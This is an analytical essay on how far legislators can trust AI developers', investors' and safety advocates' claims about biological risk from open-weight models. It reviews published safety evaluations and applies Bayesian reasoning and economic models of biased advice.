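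The researchers nevertheless wrote that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". A company trying only to reassure people would have left that out. They also retrained only gpt-oss and not its Chinese rivals, which they acknowledge made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. They reported that removing hazardous biology from the training data, and roughly halving some of the rest, had no clear effect on the model's biology scores, an unflattering result for one of OpenAI's own precautions. However, OpenAI chose most of the tests and decided for itself how much added risk was acceptable.

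Meta ran a less demanding evaluation of Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter programming model, under its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, which the company called a first iteration. The two main biological and chemical dangers the framework covers are that people with low or moderate skill could obtain medium-impact weapons and that highly skilled people could obtain high-impact biological weapons.

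Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM with three open models: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, and gpt-oss-120b. On the Virology Capabilities Test, CWM scored 23.8%, close to the human experts' 22% and far below the 40.7% for gpt-oss. CWM did not clearly beat the best of the three on any biology test. Meta rated the risk "moderate" and published the weights.

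Meta did not test a version of CWM retrained to be dangerous, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason, because someone without that expertise can download a version that an expert has already retrained. Meta said it intended to try such tests in future. Its conclusion about CWM is probably right anyway, because the model's scores were so low.

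Reflection AI, which published Beam's weights in October 2026, ran broader tests comparing the model with 12 other open models. Beam came eighth on each of two general biology tests and tied for third in virology. It came first on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, scoring 61%, only 0.3 points ahead of the next model. All 13 models beat the reference score for experts on that test, which was 31%.

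The company also gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan a hypothetical biological project on paper. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Beam users averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi users 6.6, but 17 of the 20 scored zero and one Kimi user scored 56.

Reflection said these results were not statistically significant, yet concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors". Twenty people are too few to establish that. Even if 30% of Beam's users could score points, there is about a 15% chance that a group of ten would include no more than one of them. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

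Reflection also did less than OpenAI to keep hazardous biology out of its training data. It describes removing duplicates, personal information and sexual content, but it put off filtering for particular harms until future models.

All three developers reached a conclusion that allowed them to publish. Self-interest predicts this, but honest testing would often produce the same pattern, because a developer that found a serious danger might never release the model or write a release report.

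### A baseline that rises with each release

Each of these developers compared its model with models that other companies had already published, and other developers could then compare their own models with the new one. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Meta compared CWM with gpt-oss. Reflection compared Beam with gpt-oss, a newer Meta model and ten other models.

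Meta and Reflection both used a 200-question test of molecular biology, apparently the same one. The best rival scored 47.4% in Meta's comparison and 59.3% in Reflection's. A model that scored 55% would have come third in Reflection's comparison, but it would have beaten every model in Meta's by more than seven points, and its developer would have had to explain that lead. Newer and stronger models probably account for much of the difference, though part of it may be because Reflection tested 12 rivals and Meta only three.

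Developers allow themselves to publish models that are slightly better at biology than the best one already available. OpenAI accepted a small amount of added capability, and Reflection's standard is that a model must not "materially" expand the threat. Each such increase raises the baseline for the next release, so the increases add up even if every developer can truthfully call its own immaterial.

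Self-grading permits this rise but probably hasn't caused most of it, because Chinese companies have set much of the baseline. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) wrote in October that without Beam and Meta's newest open model, more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than the best Western one. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Marshall (2026) notes that both American models still trailed the leading Chinese ones on a widely used test of computer tasks. An American developer can therefore often say truthfully that its model adds little beyond that baseline.

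The more serious problem is that Reflection defines "Limited" by comparison with other open models. If every leading open model could guide a novice through an attack, the next one to do so would still qualify as "Limited". OpenAI's "High" threshold is fixed, because it depends on what a model can help a novice do, regardless of what rival models can do. A developer could report both kinds of rating. It could use the relative rating to help decide whether withholding this particular model would achieve anything, and governments could use the fixed one to see when open models in general had become dangerous.

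Zhang points out that estimates of marginal risk need common baselines, which are hard to establish. At present, each developer chooses which rival models to compare its own with, which tests to use and how large an increase in risk counts. A government institute could help by keeping a standard list of models and scores, so that developers could not make a model look safer by comparing it with stronger rivals.

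### Meta's change of release policy

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg defended open-source AI at length. According to Fortune, he wrote a year later that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta then kept its Muse Spark models closed.

Meta partly reversed course on October 15, 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). But Meta had also just launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, explained that the company generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

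Wang's reasons may be sincere, but Meta's commercial interests now favour the same decision. The company offers developers access to its models through its own service, and it has less to sell if anyone can download the best one. The licence for Muse Spark Open also has commercial terms, under which many but not all developers can use the model free. Publishing an older model once a better one is on sale makes business sense, but a cautious company would do the same because the older model is less capable.

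"Security" might also refer to hacking and have nothing to do with biology.

Meta's written policies have become more detailed over the same period. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 policy, covers chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. With it, Meta began publishing a series of safety reports, whereas in 2025 it released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Advertising was Meta's main source of revenue throughout, so it cannot explain why the company began to disclose more.

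The findings in the new reports depend on how the model is released. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* finds the remaining risks acceptable for the model as deployed within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. Meta can monitor and change that service, so the finding does not apply to weights that anyone can download and alter. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave the open version further safety training and found that it met Meta's thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results with the model and promised the full evaluation report "soon". Publishing the full report after release would matter little for a closed model, but open weights cannot be withdrawn if outsiders find a mistake in the report.

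### Developers that publish no biological tests

Some open-weight developers have published much less. Özcan and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, Mistral had provided a scheme for screening users' inputs but no tests of what its models could do. They add that, without a common standard, one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Outsiders can learn very little from an AI developer's failure to publish a biological evaluation. Few customers expect one, and tests are expensive and can end up hurting the developer, so developers have reason to avoid them whether their models are harmless or dangerous. Outsiders would learn more from a developer's silence if governments or large customers began asking for the results. If most sellers of used cars show buyers an inspection report, for example, buyers will assume that a seller who refuses has something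 to hide.

Competitors can fill some of the gap, and they have a commercial reason to do so. Reflection wants American businesses to choose Beam over Chinese models, and its report compares how often 13 open models refused high-risk biology requests. Reflection used SecureBio's test prompts but chose its own AI graders, so its figures may differ from SecureBio's. Meta's small Muse Glimmer model refused 77.1% of the requests, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%.

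Those ten included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the leading Chinese models. Meta and Nvidia both benefit from a plentiful supply of open models, and both signed the July 2026 letter, but Meta's model refused dangerous requests more than twice as often as Nvidia's.

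## What a speaker's interest says about the truth of a claim

The fact that a company would lose money under a rule doesn't show whether AI can help people make biological weapons. Some people conclude that a speaker's motive is irrelevant and that anyone who mentions it is avoiding the argument. Logic textbooks partly support this view by warning against the genetic fallacy. *Arguments X*, a textbook chapter on bad reasoning, defines this fallacy as arguing that a claim is true or false "solely because of its origin". One of its examples is somebody who dismisses a report that tax cuts will boost growth because it appeared in the Wall Street Journal.

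In 1941, the novelist C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to the related habit of assuming that opponents are wrong and explaining what led them to their error, without refuting them. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he invents a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father correctly maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver decides that he never needs to refute anyone.

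Lewis also imagines a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his sums. His psychology becomes relevant only if they are wrong, because then there is a mistake to explain. According to a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis later wrote that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes. But a belief can have both, as when an investor starts doubting the biological risk because doubt is profitable and then finds good evidence for doubting it.

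Anjney Midha misstated what SB 1047 required, as anyone could confirm by checking the bill. His job at Andreessen Horowitz might help explain the mistake, but it isn't evidence that he made one.

The bank example is less helpful if the man asks for a loan without showing his accounts. The banker then has only the man's word, and has good reason to consider that the man wants the money.

### When it is fair to mention a motive

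Logicians call an attack on the speaker an *ad hominem* argument. Hitchcock explains in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that introductory textbooks usually treat it as a fallacy and call it "circumstantial" when it alleges self-interest. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued for decades that such attacks are sometimes legitimate.

In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993), Krabbe and Walton separate two kinds of attack that textbooks often group together. One alleges inconsistency, as when a child tells a parent who smokes to stop lecturing about smoking. The other alleges that the speaker is biased because they stand to gain. Krabbe and Walton point out that these are nearly opposites, since the child complains that the parent's words and conduct don't match, while the complaint about bias is that the speaker's words and interests match too well.

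Krabbe and Walton illustrate bias with a discussion of acid rain. Wilma says that reports of the problem are exaggerated and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of an American coal company. Krabbe and Walton think this is a fair point, especially if Wilma had not mentioned it herself. She then has to show that her view has some other support, for example by citing an independent agency that reached the same conclusion. Bob would go too far if he said that a coal director can never judge the matter fairly, because then nothing Wilma said could count.

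Wilma would still face criticism if she called acid rain a serious problem, because someone could ask why she helps to run a coal company. Open-weight developers have the same difficulty. A developer looks biased if it calls the biological risk small, and hypocritical if it calls the risk serious but keeps publishing weights. Z.ai could be accused of hypocrisy because it has both warned about openness and published weights. If critics treated both charges as decisive, no open-weight developer could say anything useful about biological risk, and legislators would lose the advice of the people who know most about these models.

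Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions for judging an ad hominem attack. He wrote them for charges of inconsistency, but two apply equally well to charges of bias. One is whether the speaker's argument depends on the speaker's credibility. The other is whether the critic concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker's credibility is in doubt. A motive alone can support only the second of these conclusions.

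### Arguments and testimony

A speaker's credibility matters more for testimony than for arguments, because listeners can check the reasons given in an argument but accept testimony on the speaker's word.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning who is also well known for warning about AI, explained the difference in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). A famous geologist and a 14-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they offer nothing else, it is sensible to believe the geologist. But suppose that each then gives a full technical case, that the two cases are equally good, and that the listener understands them and looks up the references. The geologist's advantage almost disappears. In the notation of probability,

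P(true | argument, speaker) = P(true | argument).

Once a listener knows the argument for a claim, learning who made it should not change how likely the listener thinks the claim is to be true. Yudkowsky compares this to a pavement that is slippery 90% of the time when a sprinkler is on. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, so a person who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. A person who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night.

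A speaker's salary or shares don't determine whether a claim is true. Reflection AI's trial of 20 people was too small to rule out material help to novices, and it would have been too small even if a university with no financial stake in AI had run it.

Yudkowsky accepts that a speaker's authority always carries some weight, because a better-informed speaker is more likely to know of any opposing evidence. An early commenter on the post objected that people very rarely get a full technical case in a subject they know well enough to check. The objection is especially strong for biological weapons, since developers and governments have good reason to keep the most dangerous details private. Outsiders largely have to take OpenAI's word that gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" threshold. A legislator with ten minutes and no training in biology has to rely on trust even when all of a trial's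 data is public.

A speaker's interest matters a good deal in judging a claim like Midha's that legislators were worrying about "entirely non-existent concerns", because he offered little evidence for it. It matters much less for Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that people compare a model with a search engine, because researchers have run that comparison themselves.

### How far one statement should move a listener

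Probability theory gives a way to work out how much to discount testimony. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that the biological risk from open models is serious and a 70% chance that it is negligible. (All the figures in this example are invented, and real opinions come in more than two kinds.) Someone then tells her that the risk is negligible. The standard rule for revising her estimate is

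posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are her odds before she hears the statement, here 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the speaker would make the statement if the risk were serious, divided by the chance if the risk were negligible. The posterior odds are the odds she should hold after hearing it.

Suppose the speaker is a neutral expert who says "negligible" with probability 0.8 if the risk is negligible and 0.2 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the odds that the risk is not negligible fall from 0.43 to 0.43 × 0.25 ≈ 0.11, a probability of about 10%.

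An investor in open models might call the risk "negligible" with probability 0.95 if it is negligible and 0.85 if it is serious. The ratio is 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.89, so the legislator's estimate of the probability that the risk is serious falls only from 30% to about 28%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 such situations, the risk would be serious in 300 and negligible in 700. The investor would call it "negligible" in 255 of the 300 and 665 of the 700, and 255 is about 28% of the total of 920.

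| Speaker | Statement | Chance of saying it if the risk is serious | Chance of saying it if the risk is negligible | Likelihood ratio | New estimate that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | "Negligible" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Investor | "Negligible" | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 28% |
| Neutral expert | "Serious" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 63% |
| Investor | "Serious" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 56% |

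The investor's reassurance is very weak evidence, so it lowers the estimate only slightly. If the investor would say "negligible" whatever the truth, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 30%. Yudkowsky describes this extreme case in *The Bottom Line*, where two owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the arguer's written conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

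A denial is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to make it when the danger is real. It is therefore a mistake to think, "He would say that, so it must be dangerous." A company's denials might meet that condition if it ignores baseless worries and responds only to those that could be true. If it issued denials in 60% of serious cases and 30% of negligible ones, a denial would double the odds that the danger is serious, raising an initial estimate of 30% to 46%. But a critic who treats a denial as evidence of danger needs to show that the company responds selectively, for example by pointing to a record of ignoring accusations that turned out to be false.

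A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the speaker if people believed it. In the example, the investor's admission that the risk is serious raises the estimate to 56%. The neutral expert's warning raises it further, to 63%, even though people often treat admissions against interest as better evidence than neutral testimony. An admission is stronger only if the speaker would hardly ever make it falsely. If the investor said "serious" in 15% of serious cases and 1% of negligible ones, the estimate would rise to about 87%.

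An admission also has to harm the speaker's interests in practice. OpenAI's admission that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk gave critics of the release something to use against it. Martin Casado's remark that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias did him very little harm, since everyone knew his job, and it may have made him more persuasive. A speaker who knows that listeners reward candour can concede something small to win trust for a larger claim.

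The calculation's main weakness is that nobody knows the probabilities. If the investor would say "negligible" in only half of the serious cases, instead of 85%, the same statement would lower the estimate to 18%. A listener who already distrusts investors can assume a high figure for this probability, and the result will then appear to confirm the distrust. Companies' past statements offer some guidance. If a developer sometimes admits a danger, as Meta and Z.ai have, its denials deserve more attention than those of the investor in the example.

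### Why less gets through as interests diverge

The legislator in the example treats the investor's habits as fixed, but a shrewd investor would consider how the legislator will interpret each statement. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what happens when both sides reason this way, the speaker knows more than the listener, and the speaker faces no penalty for any statement, which the listener can't verify.

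In a simple version of their model, the risk is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100. The legislator wants the strictness of a rule to match the risk. The investor knows the true level and wants a rule 10 points laxer. If the legislator believed exact figures, the investor would report 50 when the truth was 60. The legislator would learn to add 10, the investor would then subtract more, and exact figures would soon be useless.

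The legislator can still believe a vaguer message. The most the investor can credibly tell her is whether the risk is above or below 70. She then sets the rule at the middle of the range she is told, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". If the risk is exactly 70, the investor wants a rule of 60, which is 25 points from either choice. The investor prefers 35 at any lower risk and 85 at any higher risk, so it has no reason to lie.

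The investor could credibly distinguish up to seven levels of risk if the gap were 1 point, but could convey nothing if it were 25 points or more. Crawford and Sobel found that, in general, a speaker can convey more information when the two sides' preferences are more similar. The legislator in their model is never fooled, because she knows that "low" might mean anything up to 70. But she has to set a cruder rule than she would with full information, which on average leaves both of them worse off.

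Real legislators may have less protection. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studies a version in which the listener has many possible actions and understands little about their effects. In one equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour), the expert gets exactly the outcome she would have chosen herself. AI regulation looks more like this than like a scale from 0 to 100. A legislator may know that a developer wants lighter rules but not know which alternative to its proposal would be better.

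An interested speaker can also be informative on some questions but not others. Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that Crawford and Sobel's limit applies to communication along a single dimension. An open-weight developer that would always call the overall risk small might still say honestly whether its model is more dangerous in biology or in hacking, if it would gain nothing by favouring one answer.

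The model also leaves out ways a speaker can expose itself to consequences for making a false claim. A developer that publishes a test others can repeat risks embarrassment if they get a different result, so it can credibly say much more than the investor can.

### Evidence that somebody selected

An interested speaker can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to report. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, another post from 2007, Yudkowsky describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose those three flips.

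If the speaker picked the three flips before looking at the results, each head doubles the odds, and the probability rises from 50% to 89%. If the speaker always reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability falls to about 6%. A speaker who wants people to believe in heads might look through the ten results for any three heads to report. Most coins of either kind land heads at least three times in ten flips, so the probability rises only to about 59%.

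Likewise, three reassuring results from biological tests mean a lot if the developer committed to those tests in advance, and much less if it ran ten and reported only three. Hong and colleagues registered their main question in advance, so readers know they did not pick it to suit the answer. Readers can't be as sure about the gpt-oss tests, because OpenAI chose most of them.

Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to ignore inconvenient evidence. The facts an advocate selects are still true, and someone who already knows the subject well has no reason to assume the advocate is hiding anything they don't know. Selection is most dangerous for someone who is new to the subject and hears only one side.

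A weak case from a strong advocate can even count against the advocate's claim. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky explains that a listener's confidence should rise while a clever arguer keeps producing good points, and drop when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows there are no more. Andreessen Horowitz has money, lawyers and a strong incentive to find evidence that open models add little biological risk, yet its April 2026 policy paper still relied on NTIA's 2024 report. This is only a small reason to think the firm had nothing newer and better to cite, because the paper was mostly about competition and the firm may not have looked.

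### Sincere speakers and disclosed interests

None of these calculations assumes that anyone is lying. The investor's probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 could equally describe a liar, a sincere person who hears mostly from optimistic founders, or a sincere person whom a firm hired for being optimistic. A legislator can therefore discount the investor's statement without accusing anyone of dishonesty, and a critic can't prove dishonesty by showing that a speaker's statements are always convenient.

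Selection matters even more when many people agree. Suppose an investor funds the twenty most dismissive researchers in a field. If the investor could have found twenty such researchers whether or not the risk was serious, their agreement should hardly change a legislator's estimate of the risk. But if she treated their views as twenty separate statements, each as weak as the investor's, she would lower her estimate from 30% to about 4%.

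Disclosing interests is the usual remedy, but it helps only partly. In an experiment on giving and receiving advice, Chung and Harbaugh found that most participants showed some reluctance to lie, and that making an expert's incentives transparent can improve communication but does not guarantee unbiased advice. Listeners still have to guess how much to discount the advice, and may discount it too much. When Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047, legislators who knew that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up had a reason to check what she said. They still had to read the bill to find out whether the shutdown clause covered copies outside a developer's control.

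## Whether opposed motives cancel out

The legislator in the earlier example heard only from an investor who would profit if she thought the biological risk from open models was negligible. At a real hearing she would probably also hear from people who might profit if she thought it was serious. A company that sells closed models could gain from rules that burden open rivals, and a researcher who studies the danger may depend on grants from people who worry about it. Some people conclude that these opposed motives cancel out, so everyone should ignore them and discuss the evidence.

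Opposed motives cancel out only if the two biases are about equally strong. Discussing the evidence is good advice for anyone who can check it, but little help to a legislator who cannot see the evidence.

### The accusations on each side

On March 2, 2024, the investor Vinod Khosla posted on X in support of OpenAI. Elon Musk had just sued the company, partly for no longer publishing its work. Marc Andreessen accused Khosla of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" and said the United States was in a technological and economic war with China. Andreessen answered that AI "isn't nukes, it's math" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*).

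Khosla's and Andreessen's positions both suited their investments. Khosla Ventures had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. Joaquin (2024), in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, calls this the largest cheque Khosla had written in 40 years. Andreessen's firm, a16z, had backed Mistral, and he sat on Meta's board. But a16z owned OpenAI shares too, and Garfinkle (2024), in *Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla are tussling over a future*, asked why two investors "on the same team" were fighting. She thought they might be promoting their firms or might mean what they said. An outsider who knew only that both firms owned part of OpenAI could not have predicted the argument.

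Neither man mentioned biological weapons in the posts that Confino quotes. At an event covered by Newcomer, a venture capital newsletter, Khosla had called biological risk a real concern, but his main reason there for opposing open models was also China. Reilly (2024), in *Apocalypse Not*, was struck by how willing people were to invoke catastrophe to describe "their spiffy chatbots". He had a point, since comparing OpenAI's work to the atomic bomb also flatters a company that Khosla partly owned.

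Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said that nobody wanted to ban closed AI, while some people were lobbying heavily to ban or limit open AI. If he was right, only one side was seeking legal restrictions on the other. Such a law can take a rival's product off the market, whereas an open-weight developer can only compete with closed ones. It is reasonable to expect a stronger case from a company that wants the government to restrict its competitors. But LeCun's point is about who should have to justify a restriction, and it doesn't reduce the biological risk.

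The charge returned in July 2026, when Anthropic did not sign the open letter in support of open weights. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar, was among those who said Anthropic was lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors that threatened its business, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Critics can also allege motives other than money. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had been a partner at a16z, argued that the AI safety lobby was angry about losing influence, according to Fortune (2025).

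In Anthropic's reply to the July charge, Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban. He conceded that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models "would protect US AI companies from competition", but said that had never been his goal. The concession confirms that Anthropic had a commercial interest in a ban, though it was easy to make because he was describing a policy he opposed.

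Critics were not satisfied. The headline of Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." That overstates the effect of Amodei's proposals, since a developer could comply with all of them and still publish a strong, safe model. But his proposed crackdown on training on the outputs of rivals' models would slow some open developers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it had made much the same case as the letter's signatories in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's own model.

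Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he looked for the leaders of a campaign against open weights and found nobody who admitted to being one. He reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, though a few have proposed policies that would incidentally rule out open models. The charge that Anthropic wanted a ban is therefore unproven, but the company would profit from some of the rules it supports, whether or not it planned to.

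### When two biased speakers cancel

In the earlier example, the legislator initially put the probability that the risk was serious at 30%. She lowered it only to 28% after hearing "negligible" from an investor who would say so almost regardless of the truth. Suppose she then hears from a warner who profits from alarm and is equally biased in the other direction. The warner says "serious" with probability 0.95 if the risk is serious and 0.85 if it is negligible.

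If the two speakers are independent, she can multiply their likelihood ratios. Independence here means that, for a given level of risk, what one of them says doesn't depend on what the other says. The result is

(0.85/0.95) × (0.95/0.85) = 1,

so her estimate returns to 30%. The motives have cancelled exactly, and they have put her back where she started, not at 50%. Two people contradicting each other is not a sign that the question is evenly balanced.

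These two speakers would have the same argument about 81% of the time whether the risk was serious or negligible, so she learns nothing about the risk from hearing it. She can learn something only when at least one of them says something unexpected. The table shows her new estimate for several pairs of statements, again using invented probabilities.

| Investor says | Warner says | Warner's chance of saying it if the risk is serious | Warner's chance of saying it if the risk is negligible | New estimate that the risk is serious |
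|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Negligible" | "Serious" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 30% |
| "Negligible" | "Serious" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 41% |
| "Serious" | "Serious" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 59% |
| "Negligible" | "Negligible" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 11% |

The warner in the second row is badly biased, raising a false alarm half the time when the risk is negligible. But this warner's statements are a better guide to the actual risk than the investor's, so they outweigh them. Likewise, a sceptic who said "negligible" in 90% of negligible cases and 50% of serious ones would outweigh the equally biased warner and bring the estimate down to 21%. Anyone who says the motives cancel is assuming the two sides are about equally unreliable, which is a factual claim that needs evidence.

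The calculation also goes wrong if the speakers aren't independent. Two independent warners of the better kind, along with the investor, would raise the legislator's estimate to about 55%. If the second warner was only repeating the first, her estimate should stay at 41%. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of Anthropic back several organisations that warn about AI. That wouldn't make the warnings false, but it is a reason not to count each organisation as separate evidence. The same applies to the opponents of SB 1047 who cited one another in 2024.

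### What economists found about rival advisers

In the example, the speakers only make statements. Economists have studied rivals who can also reveal evidence, answer each other or look for new facts, and some of their results are more encouraging.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) tests the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant. In its model, a party can hide a fact but cannot invent one, because the listener can verify whatever is revealed. Suppose a developer and its rival both know how an AI model did on a biological test, and a legislator does not. The rival will reveal an alarming result and the developer will reveal a reassuring one, so the legislator learns the result either way, even if she knows little about biology or lobbying. If only the developer knew the result, the legislator would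 have to be well informed and suspicious enough to treat its silence as bad news.

Commercial motives cancel out only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed and they have the facts. Rivals rarely know the results of each other's private tests. They can test an open model once it is public, but by then nobody can withdraw it. On some questions the rivals aren't opposed at all. Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought SB 1047, so perhaps none of them had a commercial reason to reveal a fact that made every large developer look dangerous.

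Secrecy is the worst problem. A researcher who finds that a model helps a novice past a difficult step in making a pathogen can't responsibly publish the transcript. Researchers can publish much more when they find the model useless, so the public evidence probably looks more reassuring than the full evidence. But secrecy also lets people exaggerate the risk and say that the proof is too dangerous to show. In both cases the listener can't verify the facts, so Milgrom and Roberts's result doesn't apply.

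Listeners who can't verify anything may still learn from rivals who answer each other. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn, both of whom know the whole truth. It finds that consulting the second expert helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but not if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposite biases, the decision maker doesn't learn everything if each expert speaks only once.

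The earlier scale of risk from 0 to 100 can show why. Suppose the true risk is 60, the investor wants a rule of 50 and a warner wants 70. The legislator announces that she will set the rule at the number the investor reports, but add 20 if the warner objects. If the investor truthfully reports 60, an objection would move the rule to 80, which is no closer to what the warner wants, so the warner has no reason to object. A small lie would leave the investor worse off. If the investor reports 55, the warner objects and the rule becomes 75, which is much further than 60 from the 50 the investor wants.

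But a big one does. If the investor reports 30, the warner objects because 50 is better than 30, and the investor gets exactly the rule it wanted. Krishna and Morgan showed that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can reveal the whole truth under some conditions. This result supports holding hearings where opponents question each other instead of collecting separate letters.

Their result assumes that the experts know the truth and that the decision maker knows how biased each of them is. Neither condition holds here. Nobody knows how large the biological risk is, and an investor without a laboratory may know less about it than the legislator's own staff. Their warning about experts who share a bias is also too strong for real hearings, because a second open-weight developer may have run tests that the first did not, although the warning does apply to a second investor with no data.

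Evidence may not be found unless someone is paid to look for it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked whether one neutral investigator or two partisans would look harder when the decision maker can reward them only according to what she decides. Suppose a neutral investigator earns a bonus if the evidence changes the law in either direction. An investigator who has found a good argument for a stricter law has no incentive to look for an equally good one against it, because the two together would leave the law unchanged and there would be no bonus. Two advocates, each rewarded for winning, will both keep looking. This is one justification for having opposing lawyers in court.

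It is the best argument for welcoming motivated speakers on both sides. Reflection AI, for instance, had a commercial reason to show how rarely Chinese models refused dangerous requests, and its figures were useful. But the argument depends on each side having an advocate who can afford to look for evidence, and the advocates may also hide what they find. A trial like the one with 153 novices takes months and a well-equipped laboratory. If a closed developer paid for such a trial of a rival's model, every other closed developer would benefit too, so it might prefer to let someone else pay.

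Reputation can also restrain a biased adviser. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a planner who takes advice from the same advocate over a series of decisions and learns each time how accurate the advice was, which gives the advocate less reason to distort it. Biological attacks are too rare for this to work well. If a serious risk means a 1 in 200 chance of an attack each year and a negligible risk means almost none, ten years without an attack would lower the legislator's estimate of the probability that the risk is serious only from 30% to 29%. She can learn faster by checking smaller predictions, such as whether the next laboratory trial will find uplift.

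### How the two sides differ

Nvidia, Meta and a16z are far richer than any biosecurity non-profit, and even start-ups have paid representatives. One of these, the Little Tech Association, speaks for nearly 200 start-ups, and its director called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". But Anthropic also has a great deal to lose from cheap open models, so it is hard to say who has more at stake. It is more useful to compare what each speaker would personally lose by changing their mind. A large fund would lose part of its return if it accepted that the danger was real, while a researcher who has spent a career on biological weapons might lose a job if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

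Support for a rule is also better evidence of sincerity when the rule would burden the speaker. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on Anthropic as well as Meta, so Anthropic's cautious support for it was some evidence of sincerity. A ban on open models would have placed almost no burden on Anthropic and removed several competitors. Compulsory testing of all models, which Amodei wants, falls between these two cases. Anthropic would have to comply, but it already runs such tests, and its weights stay private if a model fails.

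Outsiders can check claims about open models more easily than claims about closed ones. Anyone with enough computing power can test a published open-weight model, but only Anthropic's staff and the testers it admits can examine a model it hasn't released. This counts in favour of open-weight developers if their claims are specific enough to test. People who warn of the risk also have an advantage, because tests can show danger more easily than safety, and a sceptic who hasn't proved a model safe may have been asked for an impossible proof.

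Closed developers see more of what users do, which is how Anthropic could disclose that some scientists had used Claude for worrying research. An open-weight developer that says it has seen no misuse may be telling the truth, but it would see little of any misuse that occurred. The legislator shouldn't refuse to listen to Anthropic just because it gains from alarm. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, describe the trade-off between an adviser who shares a leader's views but has poor information and a more biased one whose information is better or independent. Anthropic has better information, but it also decides which cases to disclose.

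The consequences of being wrong also differ. If the sceptics are wrong, a pandemic could kill millions of people, whereas if the warners are wrong, society loses some of the benefits of open models and a few companies may gain power that is hard to take back. The first error is probably worse, which should affect what the legislator does but not how likely she thinks the risk is.

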